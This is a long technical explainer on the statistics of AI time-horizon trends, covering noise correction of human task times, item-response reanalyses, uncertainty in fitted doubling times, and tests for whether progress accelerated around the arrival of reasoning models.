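Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded lengths, but it is easy to add more. A method called SIMEX, for "simulate and extrapolate", adds noise, measures how the result changes, and projects that change backwards to a state with no noise. Barry applied it in four steps:

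1. He set the amount of noise already in the data. On a natural-log scale, he gave estimated lengths a standard deviation of 1.05 and baselined lengths one of 0.78/√n, where n is the number of successful baselines. He treated SWAA lengths as exact.
2. He added random errors to the recorded lengths, with λ times the variance of the existing noise, and refitted the horizon. He repeated this 200 times for each value of λ.
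3. He divided the new horizons by the original one and fitted the curve exp(bλ) to the ratios.
4. He extended the curve to λ = −1, where the existing noise would disappear. The corrected horizon is the original one multiplied by exp(−b).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon falls 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. That makes b about 0.45, so doubling the variance of the noise would raise the horizon by 57% on average, to nearly 19 hours.

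The range around the average is very wide. When the added noise roughly equalled the noise already in the data, the 95% range ran from no change in the horizon to a 150% rise. Reversing a 150% rise means a 60% cut, and Barry says he cannot rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. The extrapolation also assumes that the errors have no consistent direction, so SIMEX cannot detect the kind of bias that worried Cunningham.

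Barry repeated the correction with other success curves, and with the public tasks left out:

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon before SIMEX | After SIMEX | After SIMEX, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own steepness | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Logistic, reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Logistic, shared steepness | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |

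On the full suite, the four curves disagree by more than three and a half hours before the correction and by about one hour after it. The curve with shared steepness barely changes, probably because results from all the AIs determine its steepness and noise near the end of the suite has little effect on it. This is another reason to prefer that curve for the newest AIs.

The SIMEX correction made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, so it flattens the recent part of the trend. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it would lengthen the doubling time from a little over three months to just under four.

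Barry also tried a much simpler correction, which was to set every length above 8 hours to 8 hours. This deliberately overcorrects, since he thinks several tasks do take 8 hours or more. Recent AIs' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%, which is less than a month of progress at a four-month doubling time. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours even though no task length did, so wildly overestimated long tasks cannot be the main reason for the high horizons. However, the cap does not correct overestimates below 8 hours, such as a two-hour task that METR recorded as six hours.

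### Whether each doubling of human time is equally hard for AI

METR's curve assumes that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer, which may not be true even if the human times are perfect. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on 26 AIs and the 228 tasks of TH1.1.

They drew on *item response theory*, the statistical theory behind many standardised tests. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together from right and wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues had instead defined a task's difficulty as the logarithm of its human time. This gives horizons directly in minutes, and one AI's horizon doesn't depend on which other AIs METR has tested. But if difficulty and human time diverge, the curve cannot adjust.

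Nguyen and Fithian's simpler statistical model allows one bend for everybody:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI's ability, β is a steepness that all AIs share, and f converts human time to difficulty. The function f is a *monotone spline*, a smooth curve, built from short pieces, that can flatten but never turn downwards. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to the logistic curve with shared steepness. Barry had also tried splines, but he fitted one to each AI separately, and they predicted no better. The shared spline is fitted to data from all 26 AIs.

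Their fuller statistical model gives each task a *latent difficulty*, which they infer from the AIs' results. This difficulty is the sum of f(log₂ t), a deviation for the task's family and a deviation for the task itself. The spread of the deviations can vary with task length, whereas Moss's Bayesian reanalysis used one spread for all lengths. The model also allows for an AI's tendency to get the same result each time it repeats a task. Nguyen and Fithian average over the deviations, so their horizons are marginal rather than typical.

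In both versions, f is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. For example, suppose AI ability rises by one unit every four months. Where difficulty rises by one unit per doubling of task length, the horizon doubles every four months. If difficulty rose by only a quarter of a unit per doubling between 2 and 30 minutes, the horizon would double every month there. AIs would cross that range in about four months instead of nearly sixteen, even though their ability was rising at the same rate.

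Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the bend improves predictions. They split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from a fit to the other four. They used four scores, each with three ways of weighting the tasks, which gave 12 measures. Two of the scores grade the horizons themselves by penalising failures on tasks shorter than an AI's horizon and successes on longer ones. Both of their statistical models beat the logistic curve with shared steepness on all 12 measures.

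Much of the improvement comes from GPT-4-era AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these horizons move outside METR's 95% intervals. Most comparisons for individual AIs are too uncertain to show a difference, so the case for the bend depends on the pooled results. All three curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the bend affects the history of the trend but hardly changes the level of the newest AIs.

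Nguyen and Fithian take the human times as given, including the experts' estimates, so timing errors could explain some of the flat stretch. If people spent the same amount of time on instructions in every task, that would steepen the curve at these lengths. With 5 minutes of instructions per task, going from a recorded 6 minutes to a recorded 12 would multiply the actual work by seven, from 1 minute to 7, and difficulty should rise steeply. But if instruction time varied a lot between tasks, it could add enough noise to the recorded lengths to flatten the curve.

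### Two plots for checking a time scale

Nguyen and Fithian propose two plots to accompany any chart of time horizons. In the time-to-difficulty plot, each task is a point, with human time on one axis and latent difficulty on the other, and the curve f runs through the points. Human time predicts difficulty well where the curve is steep compared with the scatter. This is true over METR's whole suite, but among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, human time does little to predict which ones an AI will pass.

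The other plot shows the predicted success rate at fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, as new AIs come out. Well-separated lines mean task length matters. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes run close together, so an AI with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more successful than one with a 4-minute horizon at any task length. A logistic curve with shared steepness could not have shown this, because it forces equal ratios of task length to have equal effects.

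Nguyen and Fithian's most surprising result is that the abilities from their fuller statistical model, once shifted and stretched to fit, almost perfectly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996. The abilities matched METR's horizons better than the horizons from their own model did. Their explanation is that METR's straight line uses an AI's results on every task, so a flat stretch in one part of the scale barely affects it. METR's method therefore seems to measure general ability on the suite and express it in minutes.

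The meaning of a doubling depends on what METR's horizons measure. If they are ability scores, each doubling on METR's chart represents about the same gain in ability, and the straight trend is evidence of steady improvement. If a horizon is literally the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, doublings don't all represent the same gain, because of the flat stretch.

The high R² does not confirm that the human times are right. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a shift and a stretch, which play the same roles as log₂ c and γ, so timing errors of that form would not lower R².

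A forecast of when AI will manage month-long tasks needs the literal meaning, so it needs f at lengths that METR hasn't tested, since TH1.1 stops at 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume in advance that the straight line continues for longer tasks, and f could be unusually flat or steep there. Even if AI ability kept rising at the same rate, AI would manage month-long tasks sooner than the trend implies if f were flat, and later if it were steep.

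### Inferring human times from AI results

Timing people on long tasks is expensive, so it would help to estimate missing human times from the AIs' results. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tried this in *BRIDGE*. They combined METR's 170 original tasks with four other benchmarks, used item response theory to estimate every task's difficulty from the AIs' successes and failures, and converted difficulty into minutes using METR's human times.

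On METR's tasks, difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. This fit is compatible with a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which covers about four of the more than thirteen doublings in human time. Liu and colleagues tracked the strongest AIs on the converted scale and found that horizons doubled about every six months, which they describe as independent validation of METR's trend.

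Liu and colleagues' estimate is independent in that it uses results from other benchmarks, but its minutes still come from METR. If METR's times were wrong by c and γ, the conversion would pass both errors on to every new task, and the six-month doubling time would be wrong by the same γ. Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the straight line, but it assumes METR's exponential trend.

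Their comparisons with outside human times are more useful. Cybench is a set of cybersecurity competition challenges with records of how long the first successful solution took. On the challenges that at least one AI solved, 92% of the predicted times were within a factor of two of the recorded times. This is some evidence that c is roughly right for tasks of this kind. It is weaker evidence about γ, because the R² was only 0.45. Because the errors were small, the low R² suggests that the challenges cover a fairly narrow range of lengths.

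The predictions also matched the time categories that annotators gave to SWE-bench Verified problems. That agreement is hard to interpret, because METR's contractors needed about 33 minutes per problem on four problems that the annotators had put at under 15. Either the contractors were unusually slow on those four, or the easy SWE-bench problems are easier for AIs than METR's human times would suggest. Timing more people on the same problems would help distinguish these explanations.

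## Fitting the slope to a handful of AI models

METR gets one horizon from each AI, and only a dozen or so AIs have led the field since 2019. The uncertainty in the slope therefore depends on the number of AIs, how far apart their release dates are, and how widely their horizons scatter around the trend line.

### Least squares on the logarithm of the horizon

Kwa and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons by ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. With logarithms to base 2, its slope is

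b = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

Here tᵢ is an AI's release date in months, yᵢ is log₂ of its horizon, and t̄ and ȳ are their averages over all the AIs. The doubling time is 1/b months.

The vertical distances from the line are called *residuals*. Their typical size, in doublings, is the residual spread

s = √(Σ residual² / (n − 2))

where n is the number of AIs. The standard error of the slope, which is how far it would typically miss the true value, is

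s / √(Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²)

Suppose seven AIs come out at even intervals over 15 months, while horizons really double every four months. METR might measure these horizons:

| Month | Horizon (minutes) | log₂ horizon | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 5.03 | 5.00 | +0.03 |
| 2.5 | 39 | 5.28 | 5.63 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 93 | 6.54 | 6.25 | +0.29 |
| 7.5 | 164 | 7.36 | 6.88 | +0.48 |
| 10 | 165 | 7.37 | 7.50 | −0.13 |
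| 12.5 | 164 | 7.36 | 8.13 | −0.77 |
| 15 | 588 | 9.20 | 8.75 | +0.45 |

The average date is month 7.5, so the date deviations run from −7.5 to +7.5, and their squares sum to 175. The numerator of b is 43.75, so the slope is 43.75/175 = 0.25 doublings per month. The squared residuals sum to 1.25. Dividing by 5 and taking the square root gives a residual spread of 0.5 doublings, so the standard error of the slope is 0.5/√175, or 0.038.

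With only seven points, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96. The slope is therefore about 0.25 ± 0.10 doublings per month. Inverting the ends of that range gives a doubling time between 2.9 and 6.5 months. The doubling-time interval is lopsided because equal changes in slope produce unequal changes in doubling time.

The slope fitted to these seven AIs happened to be exactly right, but the interval around it includes doubling times of both 89 and 196 days, the shortest and longest that METR published for TH1.1. Fifteen months of data were not enough to distinguish between the two.

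A residual spread of half a doubling is realistic. In January 2026, METR listed TH1.1 horizons for six AIs that had set records since 2023: two versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A line fitted to those six has a residual spread of 0.66 doublings. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's idea to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, gives horizons for ten AIs, and a line fitted to them has a residual spread of 0.36 doublings.

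### What a longer window adds

A longer window includes more AIs and puts them further from the average date. If AIs keep coming out every 2.5 months with the same scatter, doubling the window cuts the standard error by more than half:

| Window | AIs | Standard error | 95% interval for a 4-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 7 | 0.038 | 2.9 to 6.5 months |
| 30 months | 13 | 0.015 | 3.5 to 4.6 months |
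| 60 months | 25 | 0.006 | 3.8 to 4.2 months |

The gain depends on a constant doubling time. If the doubling time was 7 months for the first 45 months and 4 months for the last 15, a single line through all 25 AIs would give a doubling time of about 6.2 months, with a narrow interval of roughly 5.7 to 6.8 that excludes both real values.

METR faced this trade-off while developing the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues first measured nine AIs from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench alone, and found a doubling time of about six months with very wide error bars. Using only the AIs from 2024, they found a doubling time of about three months. They then wrote the short SWAA tasks to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as well, which extended the window back to 2019.

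The long-run slope now depends heavily on those old AIs. Among the twelve leading AIs of 2019 to early 2025, GPT-2 and GPT-3 account for about two-thirds of the sum of squared date deviations, and GPT-2 alone accounts for nearly half. The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so Kwa and colleagues tested later AIs that OpenAI described as equivalent and plotted them at the original release dates.

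In his January note for METR (2026), Kwa argued that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds, because the slope is much the same either way, and this is roughly right. With the other horizons unchanged, 0.5 seconds would shorten the 207-day doubling time to about 186 days, and 3 seconds would lengthen it to about 214. Both are well inside the published interval of 166 to 240 days, though changing one AI's horizon by a factor of six still moves the doubling time by four weeks.

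Kwa and colleagues found that weighting AIs by the precision of their horizons made little difference to the fit. Weighting could matter more as the newest AIs' horizons become harder to measure, because ordinary least squares gives a horizon with a wide error bar the same weight as any other.

### Errors that all the AIs share

An error in a horizon does not always cause an error in the slope. Suppose each AI's measured log₂ horizon is its true value plus a shared error u and an individual error vᵢ. The shared error changes the fitted slope by

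u × Σ (tᵢ − t̄) / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

which is zero, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. An easy set of tasks therefore raises the line without tilting it, and only the individual errors affect the slope.

METR's usual error bar on a horizon, a factor of about 2 in each direction, corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling. If those errors were independent across the seven AIs in the example, the estimated doubling time could range from 3.1 to 5.7 months from these errors alone. If three-quarters of their variance were shared, the range would shrink to 3.5 to 4.7 months, even though each horizon would still be uncertain by a factor of 2.

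The AIs' results suggest that a good part of the error is shared. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between two AIs' success rates across tasks. Much of that correlation arises because nearly every AI passes the short tasks and does poorly on the long ones. When they compared each success rate with the rate expected from the task's length and the AI's horizon, the correlation fell to 0.38. AIs therefore tend to do better or worse than expected on the same tasks, but far from always. Kwa was also cautious when he later described error bars for comparisons between AIs as "a bit smaller" than those for single AIs.

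The cancellation works best between AIs of similar ability. GPT-2's horizon depends on SWAA tasks that take a few seconds, while Claude Opus 4.5's depends mostly on tasks that take hours. An unusually easy set of long tasks would raise Opus 4.5's horizon but not GPT-2's. This would make the line steeper, but only slightly, because the error is spread over six years.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

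METR measures the combined effect of shared and individual errors by resampling its data. Kwa and colleagues repeat these steps 10,000 times:

1. They draw task families at random, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Within each family they have drawn, they draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task, they draw from the AIs' runs.
4. They refit every AI's success curve to the resampled data, then fit a new trend line to the new horizons.

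The published interval is the middle 95% of the 10,000 doubling times. Drawing whole families first prevents a family of 20 similar tasks from counting as 20 independent pieces of evidence. Each resample uses the same tasks for every AI, so a sample of easy tasks raises all their horizons together, and the shared part of the error doesn't affect the slope. No separate correction is needed.

For the 2019 to 2025 trend, this method gives the interval of 166 to 240 days, or roughly ±19%. A single horizon is far less certain, since it could be off by a factor of 2 in either direction. The slope is more certain because the errors are shared and the trend is long.

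### Uncertainty about tasks and uncertainty about AIs

The bootstrap shows how the slope might change with different tasks and runs, but it uses the same list of AIs every time. OpenAI might have released o1 three months later, or an Anthropic training run might have turned out better. The trend would then have been fitted to different points, even with a perfect test.

The scatter around the line gives some idea of how much this matters. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months from resampling tasks. Least squares on its ten AIs gives 4.9 months, and the scatter of their horizons implies an interval of 4.3 to 5.6 months. If the tasks happen to favour newer AIs, they can tilt the whole line without increasing the scatter, so the second interval will not reflect that error. Resampling tasks does not show how the estimate would change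 if developers had released other AIs.

The two intervals also count some of the same errors, because errors that affect only one AI increase both the scatter and the spread of the bootstrap. Adding the two intervals' variances would therefore give an interval that is somewhat too wide. A statistical model that estimated tasks, AIs and the trend together would avoid this double counting.

Kwa and colleagues did resample AIs in a separate check on their forecast. Resampling is a crude method for short trends because a resample of seven AIs contains, on average, fewer than five different ones, and in some resamples all the AIs were released at almost the same time. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it contained only seven leading AIs.

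METR's bootstrap also treats the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, the intervals around individual horizons became 14% wider. METR's published intervals for the doubling time therefore account only for uncertainty from tasks and runs, and the WeirdML interval only for uncertainty from tasks, so neither includes uncertainty from the choice of AIs.

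### Why the published doubling times differ

When METR introduced TH1.1, it compared doubling times on the old and new suites for three windows, all ending with Claude Opus 4.5:

| AIs released since | TH1.0, days (95% interval) | TH1.1, days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Kwa and colleagues' figure of 207 days is based on AIs released up to o3 in April 2025. Adding the AIs from the rest of 2025 shortened it by only 11 days, partly because the old AIs have so much influence on the long trend.

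The estimated doubling time depends more on when the window starts than on which suite is used. Moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half on TH1.1, while switching suites changes it by about a fifth at most. METR corrected the regularization mistake in March 2026, after all these estimates were made, and the correction would lengthen the recent doubling times slightly.

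The doubling time since 2024 is short partly because a window that starts then leaves out most of a flat stretch and keeps the rapid growth that followed. On TH1.1, the March 2023 GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, the November 2023 version 3.6, and GPT-4o, from May 2024, about 5, so the leading horizon rose by only half a doubling in 14 months. The window also begins inside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, which Fithian found unusually easy for AI to cross. Progress may really have accelerated as well, but choosing a starting date after seeing the data can make a noisy trend look steeper than it is.

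METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure. If eight AIs were evenly spaced over the 18 months from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, with a residual spread of half a doubling, the interval would be about 73 to 113 days. Uncertainty about tasks would widen it. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on TH1.1, notes that only six data points supported METR's original suggestion of faster progress since 2024. TH1.1 adds later AIs to that trend but still measures nearly all of them on one collection of tasks.

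The two suites give different slopes in the 2023 window mostly because of the oldest AIs. A line fitted to the TH1.1 horizons of the six record-setters that METR listed gives a doubling time of 137 days, close to METR's 131. Using all six TH1.0 horizons instead gives 172 days. Switching only the two GPT-4 versions back to their TH1.0 horizons gives 161 days, so they account for about three-quarters of the change in slope.

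The shift between TH1.0 and TH1.1 is probably more than chance, even though the 131 days on TH1.1 fall just inside TH1.0's interval for the same window, which starts at 129. METR notes that such an interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share 155 tasks, so their estimates should agree more closely than two independent ones.

METR also switched its testing software from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 after the switch, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 minutes to 270. The doubling time calculated from these two AIs fell from 113 days to 102, although neither the AIs nor the tasks had changed. Some of the difference was noise between runs, but GPT-4o scored significantly higher on Vivaria. On the new suite, the two systems gave very similar horizons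 for the three AIs that METR tested on both, so METR thinks the software accounts for a small part of the overall change.

The later four-month estimates, about 122 days, lie between the doubling times from METR's 2023 and 2024 windows. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), gave a doubling time of roughly four months. The institute's figure uses METR's own horizons, so the two estimates do not separately confirm METR's result. Newsroom America attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original plot, but Kwa and colleagues' estimate was about seven months.

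WeirdML provides a more independent comparison. Its horizons are roughly 3 to 7 times longer than METR's, at 24 minutes compared with 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, and about 38 hours compared with 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Despite this difference in level, the slopes are similar. WeirdML's doubling time is 4.8 months, about two weeks longer than METR's 131 days for a similar period.

A forecast depends heavily on the window used to fit the slope. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Two weeks later, METR published its TH1.1 doubling times. Extending the horizon of Opus 4.5 from its release in November 2025 to the end of 2026 gives about 20 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 40 hours with 131 days and 110 hours with 89 days. Her 80th percentile therefore matched the middle projection and was far below the highest.

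### Which AIs belong in the trend

METR fits its trend to AIs that were the best on its tasks when they came out. These make up 17 of the 33 AIs with TH1.0 horizons and 11 of the 14 with TH1.1 horizons. Using only these AIs is sensible for forecasting what the leading AI will be able to do, but it favours AIs whose horizons METR has overestimated, because an overestimate makes an AI more likely to set a record.

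In the seven-AI example, the sixth AI falls one minute short of the record. Leaving it out shortens the doubling time from 4.0 months to 3.6.

If the bias stays the same over time, it raises the level but doesn't change the slope. But the bias grows if METR tests more AIs of similar ability. Suppose each AI's measured horizon has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. A single AI's measured horizon is right on average, but the highest of ten equally capable AIs' horizons will be about 0.77 doublings too high on average. If the number of such AIs rose from one to ten over two years, a real doubling time of 4 months would appear to be about 3.5 months. The actual effect should be smaller, because competing AIs differ in ability and share some of their errors.

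METR also doesn't measure every release. It has limited capacity, gives priority to evaluations relevant to the risks of autonomous AI, and publishes a horizon only when it is confident in the estimate. In May 2026, METR still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If any of them had a longer horizon than the AIs METR had measured, the record line was too low at that date.

Including unreleased AIs can also change the estimated slope. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR study of how quickly Anthropic's AIs were improving on the company's own index of benchmark results. METR estimated that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported a ratio of 1.7, and METR's was higher because METR included unreleased AIs. METR also warned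 that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio.

### Related AIs and leave-one-out checks

The standard error formula assumes that the residuals are independent, but many AIs are closely related. Kwa and colleagues had seven leading AIs for 2024 and early 2025, four from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, including both o1-preview and o1 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a developer finds a better training method, several of its AIs in a row may lie above the line for the same reason.

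In the seven-AI example, suppose that each AI's residual has a correlation of 0.5 with the next one's, 0.25 with the one after that, and so on. The standard error then rises by about a quarter, and the interval for the doubling time widens from 2.9–6.5 months to 2.7–7.7 months. Even this interval is too narrow, because related AIs also make the residual spread look too small.

Removing each AI in turn and refitting the line shows how much a trend depends on any one of them. In the seven-AI example, the doubling time ranges from 3.6 to 4.7 months and is longest when the newest AI is removed. The WeirdML trend is much more stable. Its doubling time stays between about 4.8 and 5.0 months whichever of its ten AIs is left out.

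The trend fitted to METR's six record-setting AIs since 2023 is less reassuring. Leaving out any one of the four from 2025 changes the 137-day doubling time by less than three days, but leaving out the March 2023 GPT-4 shortens it to 112 days, and leaving out the November 2023 version lengthens it to 151. The 2025 AIs are close together in time, so the two from 2023 largely determine the slope.

Both are versions of GPT-4, so a stricter check is to remove them together. The remaining four AIs give a doubling time of 120 days, close to the four-month estimates, but their scatter implies a 95% interval from 66 days to nearly two years.

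## Testing whether the slope has changed

METR's long-run doubling time is 207 days, but its doubling time since 2024 is 89 days. The difference could come from a steeper slope or from a single jump in level. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If these models raised horizons once and progress then continued at its old pace, a line fitted across the jump would be too steep, and forecasts based on it would predict advances too early.

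### Shapes the trend could take

In the formulas below, t₀ is the month of the break.

| Shape | log₂ h(t) | On a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged exponential | a + t/D | One straight line |
| Jump | a + t/D, plus J from month t₀ | Two parallel lines, the later one J doublings higher |
| Change of slope | a + t/D + c × max(0, t − t₀) | A line that bends once and is straight again afterwards |
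| Steady acceleration | a + bt + ct² | A curve that keeps getting steeper |
| Levelling off | a + L/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) | An S-curve that flattens below a ceiling |

A jump and a change of slope can also happen together, giving two unrelated straight lines. The most extreme acceleration is a *hyperbola*, a + b/(T − t), which reaches infinity at date T.

A jump of J doublings brings every threshold forward by the same D × J months, where D is the doubling time in months. A shorter doubling time brings distant thresholds forward by more than near ones.

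The slope may change again. Kwa and colleagues think that training AIs to act as agents, and eventually automating AI research, would probably speed up the trend, while limits on the growth of computing power could slow it down.

### The first year after a break

Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to four, and a new leading AI comes out every three months. Horizons then rise above the old trend line by 1/4 − 1/7, or 0.107, doublings a month. A forecaster who thinks the level jumped and the slope stayed the same would estimate the jump as the first four AIs' average distance above the old line, which is 0.8 doublings.

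| Months after the break | Doublings above the old line, new slope | Doublings above the old line, jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 24 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

In the first year, the two shapes never differ by more than half a doubling, which is about the usual scatter of AIs around the trend. Results from four AIs would typically favour the right shape by a factor of only 2.8, compared with about 37 for six AIs and nearly 6,000 for eight. These figures assume that the forecaster already knows the old line and the date of the break, so telling the shapes apart takes longer with real data.

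Kwa and colleagues' main evidence that progress might have sped up was o3, which lay above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006. If the trend had not changed, an AI would be that far off about 6 times in 1,000. The result held when they used continuous scores instead of passes and failures. But the chance that at least one of their twelve leading AIs would be that far off is about 7%, which is the relevant figure if they would have remarked on any of them. We also cannot tell from one high point whether the cause was a jump, a new slope or an unusually good AI.

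### Comparing shapes fairly

A shape with more parameters always fits past data at least as well, so a close fit is weak evidence for that shape. One remedy is to hold out the later AIs, instead of some of the tasks as before, and test how well each shape predicts them. In the example above, the two shapes' predicted horizons for the AI released two years after the break differ by 1.8 doublings, or a factor of 3.4.

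Held-out prediction uses up scarce data. *Information criteria* instead use all the AIs and charge for each parameter:

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of AIs, k is the number of parameters, and RSS is the sum of squared residuals. A lower AIC is better. Raising e to half the difference in AIC between two shapes gives an evidence ratio in favour of the better one.

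Choosing the break date by looking at the data also makes a false break more likely. Even when the true trend is straight, some stretch of the data will appear to bend by chance, and a search will find it. To account for this, the forecaster simulates many sets of AIs scattered around an unbroken line, searches each set for its best break, and counts how often that break improves the fit at least as much as the break in the real data did.

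Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a simulation of this kind to test their own method for detecting acceleration. They first combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, using a model related to item response theory that works with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, so they could place an AI on the scale without a score on every benchmark. They then fitted a line with one bend to the record-setting AIs and declared an acceleration if the slope after the bend was at least twice the slope before it.

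When Ho and colleagues simulated a real doubling of the slope, the method usually detected it within two to three months. The noise in the scores mattered most, and raising it from half to four times its normal level made detection take about four times as long. But when they simulated no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a reported acceleration would multiply the odds of a real one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging cases to investigate. On real data, the method found a bend in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just short of their threshold.

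### The 2024 break in Epoch's index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, turned this scale into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It then looked for a change in slope across the 17 record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. For each of 5,000 possible dates, it fitted a line that bends but does not jump at that date, and it kept the date whose line had the smallest squared error.

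The best-fitting date for the change in slope was 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, an acceleration that Epoch rounds to 90%. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration of 40%, in October 2024.

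AIC was 48.8 for the straight line and 43.6 for the bent one, an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favor of the bent line. BIC gave a ratio of 5.7. Epoch counted the break date as a parameter, but with only 17 points, AIC also needs a small-sample correction, which adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) for k parameters and n points. This lowers the AIC ratio to about 4, or about 2 if the size of the scatter also counts as a parameter.

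The AIC values also imply that the bend removed about 42% of the squared error. If Epoch had fixed the date in advance, the p-value for a bend would be about 0.007. Correcting for a search over the middle 80% of the period, using a standard approximation, raises it to about 0.04. So the bend is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than it looks before the correction.

Epoch also resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, and the bent line had the better AIC in 90% of the resamples, so the result doesn't depend on one or two AIs. But this test doesn't measure how often a straight trend would produce such a bend, because resamples of data that bend by chance will usually bend too.

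Epoch AI had not yet tested a jump or a smooth acceleration. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight trend shapes, including a hyperbola, on four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. Epoch fitted each shape to the early AIs' results, predicted the later ones, then added one more AI to the fit and repeated. It judged the shapes mainly by their prediction error over the following six months.

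On every measure except WeirdML, separate lines for reasoning models and the rest gave the best predictions. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well on each measure, so the comparison is better evidence that the slope changed than it is for any particular shape.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives AIs only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which Epoch suggests is unlike the settings that recent training has focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a test could easily miss a break. The measures that did show acceleration cover mostly programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

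By September 2026, enough later AIs had been released to tell a jump from a new slope on the ECI. Epoch AI found that the record had risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year among the others. In September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other line, about nine months of progress at the old rate. If the jump had been the only change, the record in June 2026 would have been about 148, but Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5.

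The jump also helps explain why the earlier analysis dated the break to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. A bent line has to be continuous, so it can only reach the higher level by bending before the jump. Epoch's two lines meet in February 2024 when extended backwards.

The record has not clearly accelerated again since then. Epoch's line for reasoning models reaches 164.5 in mid-August 2026, with a 90% range of about 161 to 170 for a new record. The actual record was still 162.5. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is based on the company's own version of the index. According to Globaia, METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

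The ECI's units come from a statistical model, so a point gained in 2026 may not represent the same improvement as a point gained in 2023.

### Moss's four growth curves

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss tested the shape of the trend using only METR's TH1.1 results. His Bayesian model also fits a curve to the AIs' abilities over time. He tried four shapes: a straight line (which means exponential growth in horizons), a quadratic, a power law that can speed up or slow down, and an S-curve with a ceiling.

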